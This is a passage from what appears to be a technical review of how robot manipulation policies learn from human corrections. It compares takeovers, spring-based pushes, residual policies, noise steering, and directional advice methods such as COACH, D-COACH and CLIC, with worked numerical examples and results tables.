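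Operators used the same handle for both methods, which made the comparison fairer in one respect, because neither method suffered from the delays of a remote device. But the arm's stiffness was set to zero at each takeover, so it went slack and stopped pressing on the book. Leader arms that are already following the robot, like those Ai and colleagues built, avoid some of this disruption. The group did not test a smoother takeover.

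The learner may also favour small corrections. The network predicts one correction for each situation by direct regression, so if operators corrected similar situations in very different ways, it tends to output something in between. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this could cause problems in tasks with several distinct good actions. Takeovers probably vary more than pushes, because the operator has to supply the whole motion and can't feel what the policy was about to do. Ai and colleagues' residual policy also learned badly from takeovers, although retraining the whole policy on the same takeovers worked well.

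Retraining did not work well for Xu and colleagues, who found that the 50 new episodes had little influence next to the much larger set of original demonstrations. The two groups used different robots, tasks and amounts of data, so it's hard to tell which result is more typical. Pushes outperformed takeovers with one kind of learner, but that advantage may shrink or disappear with another.

The group tried two versions of the residual policy on each task, one that received the base policy's command as an input and one that did not, and reported the better version. For book flipping, the version with the command scored 100 percent and the one without it scored 75. But in one round of the belt task, the version with the command scored 25 percent and the one without it scored 70. The group could not tell in advance which version would do better, so someone applying the method to a new task would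 have to try both to avoid ending up with the worse one.

Software can also remove the jolt from a takeover after the fact. In *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control*, Huang, Ma and colleagues had a robot plug in USB and power connectors. When the robot failed, the operator took over with the arm's stiffness at zero and demonstrated the insertion correctly. The software then edited the recording as follows:

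1. It finds the point on the policy's path that is closest to where the operator's demonstration begins.
2. It bends the stretch of path leading up to that point so that it runs smoothly into the demonstration. The bent path has to stay close to the original, avoid sudden changes, and end where the operator started.
3. It computes a training target for each moment. Before the bend, the target is zero. Along the bend, it is the difference between the new path and the policy's command. During the demonstration, it is the difference between the operator's motion and a shadow prediction, meaning what the policy would have done from the same position.

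A residual policy trained on the edited data improved the average success rate by over 37 percent compared with several alternatives, including retraining and fine-tuning. That figure is for the whole system, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the editing. But it does show that a residual policy can learn from takeovers when the software edits them suitably. If the jolt is the main problem with takeover data, repairing the recording might work as well as using a handle to prevent the jolt.

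Added corrections do not always produce good residual policies. In Singh's experiments, a network that copied the operators' added corrections succeeded in 11 of 36 trials, compared with 12 of 36 for the base policy.

### Fifty corrections at once or a few at a time

Updating the policy often should help in principle, because each new batch of corrections then addresses the robot's current mistakes. Xu and colleagues tested this on book flipping. They trained a residual policy on 20 correction episodes, then updated it three times with ten more episodes each time. This added up to 50 episodes, the same number used to train the policy that had achieved 100 percent success.

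With each update, the policy became less stable and the operator had to push harder to keep it on course. In the final test, it failed every time because it brought the fork in too high. The group points to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network trained on new data loses what it learned from older data, and little prevents this in a small network that receives ten episodes at a time.

This problem comes from small updates, not from repeated correction in general. The belt policy did better with two batches of 50 than with one. Ai and colleagues also ran four rounds of takeovers successfully, but they retrained the whole policy on all the data collected so far. Xu and colleagues mention a similar remedy for residual policies, retraining them at the end on the corrections from every round, but they recommend collecting a large batch before updating at all.

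### What a nudge cannot do

The spring makes small corrections easy but large ones hard. Suppose the policy starts to withdraw the fork while the book is still wobbling. The operator can hold the fork in place, but the pull on the handle grows by 10 newtons for every centimetre the commanded position moves away. At 10 centimetres, the operator is holding back 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10-kilogram suitcase. If the policy responds to new images by pressing on the book again, holding the fork in place will have been enough. If it keeps withdrawing, the operator will eventually have to let go.

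The operator can delay a bad plan but can't make the policy abandon it, as with the robot heading for the wrong cup. Xu and colleagues designed the controller so that people could influence the policy without fully overriding it. They see the limit on large corrections as an advantage because it keeps the data close to the policy's own behaviour. *RFS* sets an explicit limit for the same reason, capping each correction at 1.5 centimetres of hand movement and 0.05 radians (about three degrees) of finger movement. Under that cap, a single correction would leave the gripper half a centimetre short of the cup.

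The plug-insertion study used a kind of recovery that such limits rule out. After a failure on the real robot, the gripper moved to about eight centimetres above the correct socket, and the operator demonstrated the insertion from there. To hold an eight-centimetre offset on Xu and colleagues' handle, an operator would have to apply 80 newtons, and would have little chance of guiding a plug accurately at that force.

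The method also depends on how good the base policy is. Xu and colleagues advise waiting until the base policy succeeds at least 10 to 20 percent of the time before collecting corrections for a residual policy. This is a rule of thumb from their experiments, and the belt policy, at 15.6 percent, was within that range. A policy that rarely gets close to finishing needs large corrections almost everywhere and has few stretches of good motion to label with a zero correction.

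## Training a correction layer on top of a frozen policy

Suppose an operator has moved the descending gripper two centimetres to the left on fifty runs. Developers can use those recordings in several ways, whether the operator took over or pushed the gripper.

Researchers can change the policy's own weights by retraining it on old and new data together or fine-tuning it on the new data. Kelly et al., Ai et al. and Zhu et al. do this with data from takeovers. It also works with added corrections. Li et al. fine-tune on the motions the robot executed in copilot mode. In *Online Imitation Learning for Manipulation via Decaying Relative Correction through Teleoperation* (2025), the operator's offset fades out after each correction. The system updates a diffusion policy after every ten corrected runs, drawing equally on old and new data.

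Developers can also freeze the policy and train a residual policy to add the missing two centimetres to its output. Xu and colleagues trained theirs on operators' pushes. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained theirs on takeovers in *TRANSIC*, as did Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) in *Q-OIL* and Huang, Ma and colleagues in their plug-insertion study, *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control*.

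Researchers can also keep the policy frozen and steer how it generates a motion. *FlowDAgger* (Murray, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *UniSteer* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) choose the random numbers from which the policy starts. *FlowCorrect* (Welte, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the steps that turn those numbers into a motion.

| How the operator corrects | Retrain or fine-tune the whole policy | Train a residual policy | Steer the frozen policy from inside |
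|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Kelly and colleagues; Ai and colleagues; Zhu and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues; Huang and colleagues; Teegavarapu and colleagues | Murray and colleagues; Lu and colleagues |
| Added correction | Li and colleagues (copilot mode); *Online Imitation Learning for Manipulation via Decaying Relative Correction through Teleoperation* | Xu and colleagues | Welte and colleagues |

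### TRANSIC: a residual policy with a switch

Jiang and colleagues wanted to use policies trained in simulation on a real robot arm. Such policies often fail because real friction, cameras and motors differ from the simulated ones. TRANSIC leaves the simulation-trained policy alone and learns the difference from an operator:

1. In simulation, a teacher policy learns each task by trial and error, using exact object positions that a real robot would not have. A student policy learns to imitate 10,000 of the teacher's successful runs from 3D point data, which real cameras can supply. The student becomes the base policy.
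2. The base policy runs on the real arm, and the operator decides at each step whether to intervene. If so, they take over with a SpaceMouse.
3. The system records the arm's joint positions before and after each correction. A residual network learns to predict the difference from the 3D data and the base policy's command.
4. A second output of the network, the gate, learns to recognise the moments at which the operator intervened. When the robot later runs alone, the system adds the residual only while the gate is open.

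The four tasks are steps in assembling a small table: pushing the tabletop into a corner, grasping a leg, inserting it, and screwing it in. Operators gave 62, 434, 489 and 58 corrections respectively. The group then ran each method 20 times per task on the real robot.

| Method | Push | Grasp | Insert | Screw | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRANSIC | 100% | 95% | 45% | 85% | 81% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), which gives corrections extra weight | 65% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 46% |
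| HG-DAgger | 65% | 30% | 35% | 40% | 43% |
| Simulation policy fine-tuned by behaviour cloning | 55% | 35% | 15% | 50% | 39% |
| Simulation policy trained with varied physics and noisy data | 35% | 60% | 15% | 35% | 36% |
| Simulation policy fine-tuned with rewards | 0% | 0% | 25% | 65% | 23% |
| Behaviour cloning on real data only | 40% | 25% | 10% | 15% | 23% |
| The same, with a network that has memory | 40% | 0% | 5% | 25% | 18% |
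| Simulation policy without the varied training | 10% | 35% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Reward-based learning on real data only | 5% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 3% |

In the grasping column, every method that updated the simulation policy's weights did worse than the 60 percent that the policy achieved without corrections. When the methods used all of the corrections instead of half, TRANSIC's success at grasping rose from 80 to 95 percent, while IWR's fell from 65 to 40, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to catastrophic forgetting.

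Part of TRANSIC's lead may come from how the researchers did the fine-tuning. TRANSIC describes HG-DAgger as training only on the human's segments, with nothing to preserve what the network learned in simulation. Ai and colleagues mixed takeovers with the original demonstrations, and their retrained policies easily beat a residual policy.

The gate raised TRANSIC's success rate on the screwing task from 55 to 85 percent. Operators intervened in only about a fifth of the steps, and the gate lets the residual network train on those alone instead of mostly on steps where the correction is zero. The learned gate worked about as well as a human operator deciding when to apply the residual, with average success rates of 81 and 82 percent respectively.

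### Letting a force sensor call the operator

TRANSIC's operator has to watch every run. Huang and colleagues use force sensing to reduce this work. Their base policy predicts the forces the arm will meet as well as its positions. Fifty times a second, the software compares predicted and measured forces and torques and adds up the differences. If a plug lands on the face of the socket when the policy predicted it would slide in, the total jumps, and the robot pauses and signals the operator for help.

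The group set the alarm threshold for each task so that it caught every failure, then counted false alarms. On average, 98.8 percent of the alarms based on force were real failures, compared with 73 to 76 percent for three other signals, such as the error in predicted position. The gap was widest for a real two-pin plug, where force scored 100 percent and the other signals scored 36 to 50 percent. Each task had only 50 test samples, and if the group also used them to set the thresholds, the results overstate the accuracy of all the detectors.

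A force alarm suits plug insertion because a failed insertion produces contact. It would be less useful when the gripper descends beside the cup, because the forces stay normal until the gripper hits something.

The software bends the failed path into the operator's demonstration and also labels the part of the failed path beyond the bend. For each of the policy's commands in that part, it finds the nearest pose in the demonstration and uses the difference between the two as the training target. The residual policy therefore learns to pull the robot back from places where the operator never demonstrated anything.

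These extra labels mattered most. On a simulated two-pin plug, the base policy succeeded 28 percent of the time, and the residual policy trained on all the labels succeeded 96 percent of the time. Removing the labels beyond the bend lowered that to 42 percent. Removing the labels for the bend itself, which smooth the transition, lowered it only to 92 percent, or two fewer successes in 50 trials. This is some evidence against the idea that the jolt at the switch is what spoils takeover data, although a program generated the corrections in simulation and may have produced cleaner data than a person would.

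Across two simulated and three real tasks, the full system averaged a 77.2 percent success rate, compared with 40.0 percent for fine-tuning, the best alternative, and 32.4 percent for the base policy. With the real two-pin plug, adding the residual to the frozen policy raised success from 68 to 96 percent. HG-DAgger, retraining and fine-tuning all reduced the base policy's success rate to between 28 and 36 percent. Retraining and fine-tuning used whole edited runs, including the part the policy controlled before the correction, which may have reinforced its mistakes.

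### Converting a correction into starting noise

A residual policy can add any motion, including one that makes no sense when combined with the base policy's. Noise steering tries to avoid this by having the base policy generate the corrected motion itself.

Many VLAs use flow matching, a close relative of diffusion that turns random starting numbers into an action chunk in about ten steps. For a given set of camera images, the same starting numbers always produce the same chunk. A small network that picks the starting numbers can therefore control the robot without changing the policy.

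But operators correct motions, and nobody can look at a gripper and say which random numbers would have sent it further left. Murray and colleagues find them by running the policy backwards from the operator's action. Each forward step has the form

new value = old value + step size × velocity

where the network computes the velocity from the old value. Going backwards, the new value is known and the old one is not, so the software has to guess it and improve the guess.

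Suppose the step size is 0.1, the velocity is 5 × (1 − old value), and the new value is 0.8. The software first guesses that the old value was also 0.8. The velocity would then be 1, which puts the old value at 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. Using 0.7 as the next guess gives 0.65, then 0.625, and the guesses keep approaching the correct value, 0.6. The error halves each time. It shrinks whenever the step size multiplied by the steepest rate at which the velocity changes with the value is less than one.

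FlowDAgger makes five such guesses per step. Stopping after the first is quicker, but on a simulated assembly task, a network trained on those rough conversions succeeded only 59 percent of the time. The base policy succeeded 64 percent of the time, and a network trained using five guesses succeeded 87 percent of the time.

The small network then learns to output the recovered noise when given similar images. Half of each training batch comes from corrections. The other half comes from the robot's successful unaided runs, paired with the noise that produced them, so the network also learns to preserve behaviour that already works.

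Murray and colleagues compared several learners on the VLA π0.5 in 12 simulated tasks, with 50 extra runs per task. Three of the learners received corrections collected in the same way:

- FlowDAgger raised average success from 53 to 78 percent.
- LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights inside the policy, reached 68 percent.
- A residual policy reached 64 percent.

The residual policy was the best method at locking a door, where a small, consistent offset was enough. On the assembly task, it did worse than the base policy. Fine-tuning all the weights on 50 new demonstrations gave 71 percent, but those demonstrations contained no corrections, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of learner.

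On eight real-robot tasks, FlowDAgger used 5 to 20 corrected runs per task and raised average success from 48 to 77 percent, while full fine-tuning reached 65 percent. The largest gain was in packing a toolbox, from 13 to 80 percent. These experiments did not include a residual policy.

Lu and colleagues convert takeovers into noise in much the same way, then let the network improve by trial and error. On four real tasks, the success rate rose from 20 to 90 percent after an average of 66 minutes of training. Trial and error without human help reached 55 percent, and a DAgger baseline reached 60 percent. The baseline learned from complete human runs, eight per round, so the two methods differed in their training data as well as in how they learned.

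A test on two of the tasks shows more clearly what the corrections contribute. Corrections alone brought the noise network to 82.5 percent and trial and error alone brought it to 60 percent, while corrections followed by trial and error brought it to 95 percent. The reverse order gave 80 percent, perhaps because imitating the corrections afterward overwrote what the network had learned from rewards.

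Trial and error can improve a residual policy too. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that when eight people corrected simulated robots, their corrections were often worse than their demonstrations. Their method, Q-OIL, therefore treats a correction as a hint about where to search. It adds a small bonus to the reward for the moves the human made, and prevents the bonus from counting towards earlier moves. Otherwise the robot could learn to get stuck, because the corrections that follow earn a bonus.

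With a residual policy on top of a pretrained vision-language-action model, Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 runs, while a version without the bonus never succeeded. In a pouring task, Q-OIL succeeded in 7 of 10 runs and the version without the bonus in 3 of 10.

### What freezing protects

Murray and colleagues tested this directly. They adapted π0.5 to a hammering task, then checked five other tasks that it could already do.

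| Learner | Hammering | Average of the five other tasks | Pushing (one of the five) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 40% | 96% | 96% |
| FlowDAgger | 84% | 88% | 56% |
| Residual policy | 56% | 69% | 8% |
| LoRA | 68% | 30% | 36% |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 80% | 2% | 0% |

Full fine-tuning almost wiped out the policy's other skills. The test was harsh because the new data covered only hammering, and mixing in old data would probably have preserved some of those skills. However, developers who download a pretrained policy may not have its original training data.

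The residual policy's score at pushing shows that freezing the base policy's weights doesn't fully protect the robot's behaviour, which also depends on what the new layer does in states where nobody corrected it. The base policy could still push as well as before, but the layer kept adding motions it had learned from hammering. FlowDAgger had less of this problem but still lost 40 points at pushing.

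Removing the layer restores the original policy exactly, so a robot could load the layer for hammering and unload it for everything else. This is harder when only some steps within a task need the correction, because the software then needs a gate that can detect those steps from the camera images.

A frozen policy also takes less memory and time to adapt. FlowDAgger trains in about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory, no more than π0.5 needs to run. Welte and colleagues trained FlowCorrect in 30 minutes using 4.4 gigabytes, while retraining took 53 minutes and 19.2 gigabytes.

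### Where the layer fails

Welte and colleagues also compared the two approaches on identical corrections. Their operator held a button on a virtual-reality controller and nudged the arm while the policy kept running. These corrections were used to train a small adapter, with about 10,000 weights, that adjusts the steps by which the policy turns noise into motion. A gate controls when the adapter is used. For each of four tasks, the operator gave ten corrected runs in each of four situations where the base policy did badly.

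In those 16 situations, the base policy succeeded in 4 of 160 trials, FlowCorrect in 134 and the retrained policy in 147. But FlowCorrect did best over a grid of 30 starting positions per task, most of them uncorrected, where it averaged 65 percent success, compared with 57.5 percent for the retrained policy and about 50 percent for the base policy. Without its gate, FlowCorrect fell to 54 percent.

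Most of FlowCorrect's failures in the corrected situations occurred in a few of those situations. In one pick-and-place position, it succeeded in 3 of 10 trials. The operator had corrected a nearby position in a different direction, and the adapter applied that correction in both places. In a pouring task with a smaller cup than the policy had trained on, it succeeded in 2 of 10 trials. Retraining on the same corrections succeeded every time in both cases. The smaller cup required a different response to the object's shape, and the researchers suspect that the adapter, which mostly shifts positions, could not pick up on such cues.

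When the base policy has the wrong plan, such as reaching for the wrong cup, a residual policy has to cancel the whole motion, as an operator's push would. Noise steering can do better if the base policy has learned to reach for either cup, because different starting noise may then select the right one. If the base policy has never learned the necessary motion, there may be no noise that produces it.

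Lu and colleagues prove that every possible action can be produced from some starting noise, if the velocity changes smoothly enough. But an unusual action may require noise unlike any used in training, and the policy's output is less reliable for such noise. Murray and colleagues warn that the conversion may then recover only the closest motion the policy can produce, and suggest collecting more data or changing the weights.

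A policy with a low success rate may still have a sound plan. FlowDAgger raised the toolbox policy's success rate from 13 to 80 percent, so what the policy had already learned was apparently enough to correct its failures. With a real USB plug, however, Huang and colleagues' residual policy raised success only from 4 to 22 percent. Changing the weights did worse, with fine-tuning reaching 10 percent and the retrained policy failing in all 50 trials.

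## Directional advice

The operator has to move the arm to take over or to push. With directional advice, they only press a key such as "left", so the software has to assume a distance or work it out from further advice.

Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar published the basic algorithm, COACH (Corrective Advice Communicated by Humans), in 2015. They intended it for people with no expertise in the task.

### COACH line by line

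COACH learns two functions of the robot's current situation, or state. One is the policy. The other, H, predicts what advice the operator will give. Both are weighted sums of the same features (numbers that describe the state), so learning means adjusting weights. Wout, Scholten and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback*, set out the loop that runs at every time step:

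1. The software reads the state s.
2. The policy computes an action a, and the robot executes it.
3. The operator may give advice h on a dimension of the action: +1 for "more", −1 for "less". If there is no advice, h is 0 and the software skips the remaining steps.
4. The software moves its prediction H(s) towards h by a fraction β of the difference between them.
5. It sets the step size to |H(s)| + c, where c is a small constant that keeps the steps from shrinking to nothing.
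6. It adds step size × h × e × features to the policy's weights, which moves the action in the advised direction.

The assumed size of the error, e, must be fixed in advance, and H partly compensates for this. If the operator keeps giving the same advice in the same state, H approaches +1 or −1 and the steps grow, which is useful because the action is probably still far off. If the advice alternates, the action is probably close to right, and H stays near zero and keeps the steps small.

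Advice has to correspond to a dimension of the action. If the action is a set of gripper velocities, "slower" during the descent means raising the vertical velocity from −2 towards −1 centimetres per second. If the action is a target position, "slower" doesn't correspond to any single dimension.

### Five key presses

Suppose the policy should move the gripper left at 2 centimetres per second but outputs 0. Suppose also that this state has a single feature equal to 1, so each press changes the action by exactly step size × e. Let e be 1 centimetre per second, β be 0.5, c be 0.25, and H start at 0.

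| Press | Advice h | New H | Step size | New leftward speed (cm/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 (left) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | +1 (left) | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| 3 | +1 (left) | 0.88 | 1.13 | 2.88 |
| 4 | −1 (right) | −0.06 | 0.31 | 2.56 |
| 5 | −1 (right) | −0.53 | 0.78 | 1.78 |

The third press overshoots because H has been growing. The fourth is in the opposite direction to the first three, which brings H close to zero and makes the step small. After five presses, the speed is within about 0.25 cm/s of the correct value.

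Let e be 4. The first press takes the speed to 3. The operator then presses "right", which lowers it to 1, "left", which raises it to 3.5, and "right" again, which lowers it to 1.25. Each press is correct, but the gripper keeps swinging. Because the step size never falls below c, no press can change the speed by less than 1 centimetre per second. If e is 0.1 instead, the operator has to press "left" 17 times in a row. The developer therefore needs a rough idea of how large the robot's errors will be.

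### A different algorithm with the same name

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) introduced another COACH, short for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". It learns from evaluative feedback, in which a trainer rates how good or bad an action was. A bad rating would discourage the gripper from descending straight down, but it would not indicate whether to go left or right. The name "Deep COACH" is also ambiguous, because researchers have used it for extensions of both algorithms.

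The 2017 study also found that people rate an action relative to what the learner usually does. Online participants trained a virtual dog and rated its steps from −50 to 50. The same step averaged +9.8 among people whose dog had previously behaved badly and −18.3 among people whose dog had already been taking that route.

### Deep networks and stored advice

The original COACH depends on hand-designed features, which are impractical for camera images. In 2018, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues introduced D-COACH, which uses a deep neural network in their place. Instead of H, it uses a replay buffer that stores each label (executed action + h × e) so the network can train on it repeatedly. When advice arrives, the network trains immediately on the new label, then on a random batch from the buffer. It also trains on a stored batch every ten time steps.

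The group tested the buffer on balancing a pole on a cart and driving in a racing game. A program simulated the teacher by comparing the learner's action with that of a good policy and giving the direction of the difference. The learner did better with the buffer and advice that was wrong 20 percent of the time than with perfect advice and no buffer.

Ten people with about five minutes of practice also trained policies, but their policies learned more slowly than those trained by an error-free simulated teacher. An experienced teacher spent about 75 minutes training a policy for the racing game. It scored 903 on average, and 900 counts as solving the game. The best of five trial-and-error systems in the comparison scored 906.

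For human teachers in the racing game, the group made each key correct several dimensions at once. "Left" also meant less acceleration, and "forward" meant more acceleration and less braking. This worked better than correcting each dimension separately, but someone had to know beforehand which changes belong together.

The first D-COACH needed a separate recording session to train the layers that process images. Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces*, trained those layers during the advice session. Ten people using arrow keys needed about 45 percent less time than with the first D-COACH to train the racing policy, and over 80 percent less to train a simulated wheeled robot to follow a road. An experienced teacher trained the real wheeled robot from scratch in six minutes. Neither study compared directional advice with takeovers.

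### Using uncertainty to set the step

Wout and colleagues looked for a way to avoid both the hand-designed features and the fixed e. They used Gaussian processes, models that predict from stored examples and also estimate how uncertain each prediction is. The uncertainty grows with distance from the examples. Their version of COACH has one Gaussian process for the policy and one for the operator's advice, and updates the action like this:

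new action = executed action + h × (policy uncertainty + advice uncertainty + small constant)

The first press in an unfamiliar state produces a large change because the advice model is uncertain there. The model considers the action as well as the state, so if the operator keeps pressing "left", the action keeps reaching values that have received no advice, and the uncertainty and the steps stay large. The steps shrink when the action returns to values that have already received advice. The software can also use this uncertainty to decide when to ask for advice.

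With simulated teachers who commented on 5 percent of the time steps, the Gaussian-process version learned faster than COACH at balancing a pendulum and a pole on a cart. The difference was largest in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. COACH needed 24 hand-chosen settings just to define its features and never learned to play the game, while the Gaussian-process version did well.

Four people then trained both algorithms. The result was the same on Lunar Lander, but there was no clear difference between the algorithms on the two easier tasks. The researchers noticed that people adapt by pressing again when a correction has too little effect. Simulated teachers don't do this, so tests that use them may overstate the harm done by a badly chosen step size. The researchers ran all of these tests in simulation and tested requests for advice only with simulated teachers.

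### Why old advice goes stale

Directional advice is relative to what the policy was doing when the operator gave it. Suppose the policy outputs a leftward speed of 0, the operator presses "left", and D-COACH stores a label of 1. After more training, the policy outputs 2, which is correct. When the old label comes up again in a training batch, it pulls the policy back towards 1. The operator was right that 0 was too slow, but the label is wrong because D-COACH recorded "more than 0" as "exactly 1".

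The same thing can happen on the other axes. If the operator gives no advice on the descent, the label repeats the robot's descent speed at that moment. The operator may not have been paying attention to that speed, but each replay trains the policy to reproduce it.

One remedy is to keep only recent advice. D-COACH's buffer held 200 labels for the pole task and 1,000 for the racing game. But a small buffer also discards advice about situations the robot rarely meets. Wout and colleagues' method replaces the most similar stored example when new advice arrives in a familiar state, so the old action no longer affects the policy.

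### From a target to a set of acceptable actions

In *From Action Labels to Sets*, Li and colleagues use the same directional advice as earlier methods but change how the learner interprets it. Their algorithm, CLIC (Contrastive policy Learning from Interactive Corrections), treats each piece of advice as ruling out some actions and allowing the rest. Some other methods instead treat a correction as evidence about the person's goals.

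In the simplest version, the allowed actions are those closer to the suggested action than to the one the robot executed. Take the gripper again, with e at 0.5 and a correct leftward speed of 2:

- At a speed of 0, the operator presses "left". The suggested speed is 0.5, so CLIC allows speeds above 0.25.
- At 3, the operator presses "right", which rules out speeds above 2.75.
- At 1.5, they press "left", which rules out speeds below 1.75.
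- At 2.4, they press "right", which rules out speeds above 2.15.

The allowed range is now 1.75 to 2.15. The correct speed has been inside the range all along, and the first piece of advice still agrees with the last. The choice of e still matters, though less than in COACH. If e had been 2 at the third press, CLIC would have ruled out everything below 2.5, including the correct speed.

When actions have several dimensions, this rule still leaves half of all possible actions, including some that move quickly left and upwards. CLIC therefore narrows the set to roughly a cone that opens in the advised direction. On a simulated task of placing a square nut on a peg, success fell when the cone was wider than 120 degrees, because too many bad actions remained. When the advice was 45 degrees off, success fell if the cone was narrower than 90 degrees, because the correct action could lie outside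 it.

CLIC trains a policy network to score possible actions, raising the probability of the allowed ones, and does not store a map of allowed actions for every state. Actions that the policy already scores highly get more weight, so the policy changes gradually. Performance was much worse when all allowed actions had equal weight.

Li and colleagues prove that, in any given state, the set eventually contains only good actions. The proof assumes that the policy keeps trying all the remaining actions, that the teacher has some chance of correcting each bad one, and that every piece of advice leaves at least one good action in the set. A robot rarely returns to exactly the same state, so in practice CLIC relies on the network to apply advice to similar states.

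The group compared several learners on four simulated tasks, using a teacher that gave only directions:

| Learner | Push a T-shaped block | Nut on peg | Pick up a can | Lift with two arms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIC | 85.3% | 94.0% | 98.3% | 95.5% | 93.3% |
| CLIC with a simpler policy that has one best action per state | 73.3% | 6.5% | 89.0% | 92.0% | 65.2% |
| D-COACH | 52.0% | 24.3% | 69.3% | 11.5% | 39.3% |
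| Diffusion policy trained on exact labels | 6.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |

The diffusion policy averaged 96.0 percent on these tasks when the teacher supplied complete actions, so the network could learn them. It failed when training used rough suggestions as exact targets.

CLIC also handled incomplete corrections better than D-COACH. When the teacher gave full commands to only one of the two arms at a time, CLIC succeeded 99.0 percent of the time and D-COACH 68.7 percent. CLIC can leave the uncorrected arm's action unconstrained instead of training on it.

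The simulated teacher's advice was better than a person's would be. It gave an exact direction in the action space, such as three parts left to one part down, while someone with arrow keys can indicate only left, down or an even diagonal. Even with perfect directions, CLIC learned more slowly when the advice left out distance. It took about 43,400 time steps to get close to its final success rate, compared with 31,200 when the teacher gave complete actions.

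### Sets for whole chunks of motion

CLIC's policy outputs one action at a time, while most current policies output chunks of actions. *Set-Supervised Diffusion Policy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ext

ends the idea to chunks with a method called SDP, which learns from takeovers. During each takeover, the system also records the policy's shadow predictions.

For each step in the chunk, SDP draws a ball around the human's action. The ball's radius is a fixed fraction of the distance between the human's action and the robot's, so a smaller disagreement produces a smaller ball. The policy then generates a chunk as usual, but after each denoising step, the software replaces any action outside its ball with the human's action. The policy trains on the finished chunk, which can keep the parts of the policy's own motion that were already acceptable.

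On four simulated tasks, SDP averaged 91.8 percent success, compared with 87.8 percent for a diffusion policy trained to copy the human's actions exactly. With random noise added to the corrections, the averages fell to 86.5 and 71.1 percent. Sets seem to help most when the corrections are imprecise.

SDP and the exact copier were both trained to push a T-shaped block into a U-shaped one on a real robot. After training on 50 demonstrations, neither policy solved any of the 40 hard starting positions. After 40 more episodes with interventions, SDP solved 35 and the exact copier 23. The interventions corrected an SDP policy's mistakes, which may have given SDP an advantage.

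SDP can't learn from directional advice. It assumes that every action in the human's chunk improves on the robot's action at the same step, given only what the robot saw at the start. This is reasonable for a takeover, in which the human performs the whole movement. But "left" may be correct for the first few steps of a chunk and wrong by the tenth, when the gripper is already above the cup.

Another approach is to train the policy to prefer the human's chunk to the robot's, without defining a set. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called PHIL that does this. On real tasks, a diffusion policy trained with PHIL averaged 70.3 percent success, compared with 44.0 percent with HG-DAgger. In SDP's simulated tests, however, a learner based on such comparisons averaged only 69.1 percent, well below exact copying. PHIL also shows operators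 the robot's planned motion in a headset so that they can take over before a mistake, which may account for much of its gain.

### Spoken directions

People can also give directions in words. In *No, to the Right*, Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues (2023) built LILAC, which lets an operator steer a robot arm with a joystick and change what the joystick does by speaking.

The arm's hand can move in six ways, three for position and three for rotation, but the joystick has only two axes. A network uses the operator's words, and the scene where it matters, to choose two directions of movement in this six-dimensional space, and assigns one to each axis. After "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", pressing the joystick down might bring the hand to the book. If the book then reaches the shelf at the wrong angle, the operator can say "tilt down a little bit", and the joystick will tilt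 the hand. When the tilt is right, the operator presses a button to cancel the correction and restore the previous controls.

The operator's words give only the direction, and the joystick sets the distance and timing. This avoids having to guess e, but the operator has to keep steering. It also leaves the system less to learn, and 10 to 20 demonstrations were enough. GPT-3, a language model, separates phrases that depend on the surroundings, such as "towards the blue marker", from those that don't, such as "left".

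Twelve people used three systems: LILAC, a version of LILAC that accepted only the initial instruction, and a robot that followed instructions on its own. They completed more tasks with LILAC and found it more reliable and precise. These results measure the person and robot working together, not a policy trained on the corrections. Other systems reuse spoken corrections as training data, according to the survey *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026).

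A policy that accepts text may react to a correction without moving in the direction it calls for. *RoboThink* (2026) tests for this by adding a sentence about a drift in the robot's motion and measuring how the next planned chunk of actions changes. Fast-WAM, an existing model, changed its motion when the sentence was added, but it moved the same way when the sentence described the opposite drift. RoboThink's policy moved within about 18 degrees of the right direction on average, and it reversed direction when the sentence described the opposite drift.

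Such feedback corrected the drift but did not help when the policy had misunderstood its instruction. Even a correct new instruction often came too late. Once the robot had executed three chunks of the wrong task, the policy completed the right one only 7 percent of the time. This rose to 91 percent when the robot first retraced its movements. In this system, an AI agent monitors the robot and rewrites its instructions, so the results do not show how well people would word their corrections.

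### What the operator saves, and what the learner misses

Li and colleagues cite earlier research for the view that directional advice takes less mental effort than demonstrations, but they did not measure workload in their CLIC experiments. The total effort depends on how easy each key press is, how many presses the robot needs, and how long someone has to watch it.

*Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa, 2021) analyses this trade-off mathematically. If following the feedback always achieves at least a fraction q of the possible improvement, then under the paper's assumptions the total excess loss from the robot's mistakes over T rounds grows no faster than √T/q. The average per round therefore falls towards zero, so feedback that only points the right way can be enough in the long run. But guaranteeing the same average with a q of 0.1 instead of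 1 takes 100 times as many rounds. This is a worst case, and CLIC's 40 percent increase in training time was far smaller.

Advice also arrives late. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay in human feedback at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. A gripper descending at two centimetres per second travels up to 1.6 centimetres in that time, so the software may match "left" to the wrong moment. COACH has an optional module that allows for the delay by assigning advice to earlier actions. If the robot is executing a long chunk of planned movements, the software also has to decide which of them the advice should change.

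Directional advice can work for movements too fast to demonstrate. Li and colleagues used CLIC to teach a robot arm to catch a ball. Their operator could not guide the arm and close the hand in time, so instead gave occasional advice on either the arm's motion or the hand's, without having to coordinate the two. By the end of training, the robot caught the ball on the first attempt 40 percent of the time and always within two attempts.

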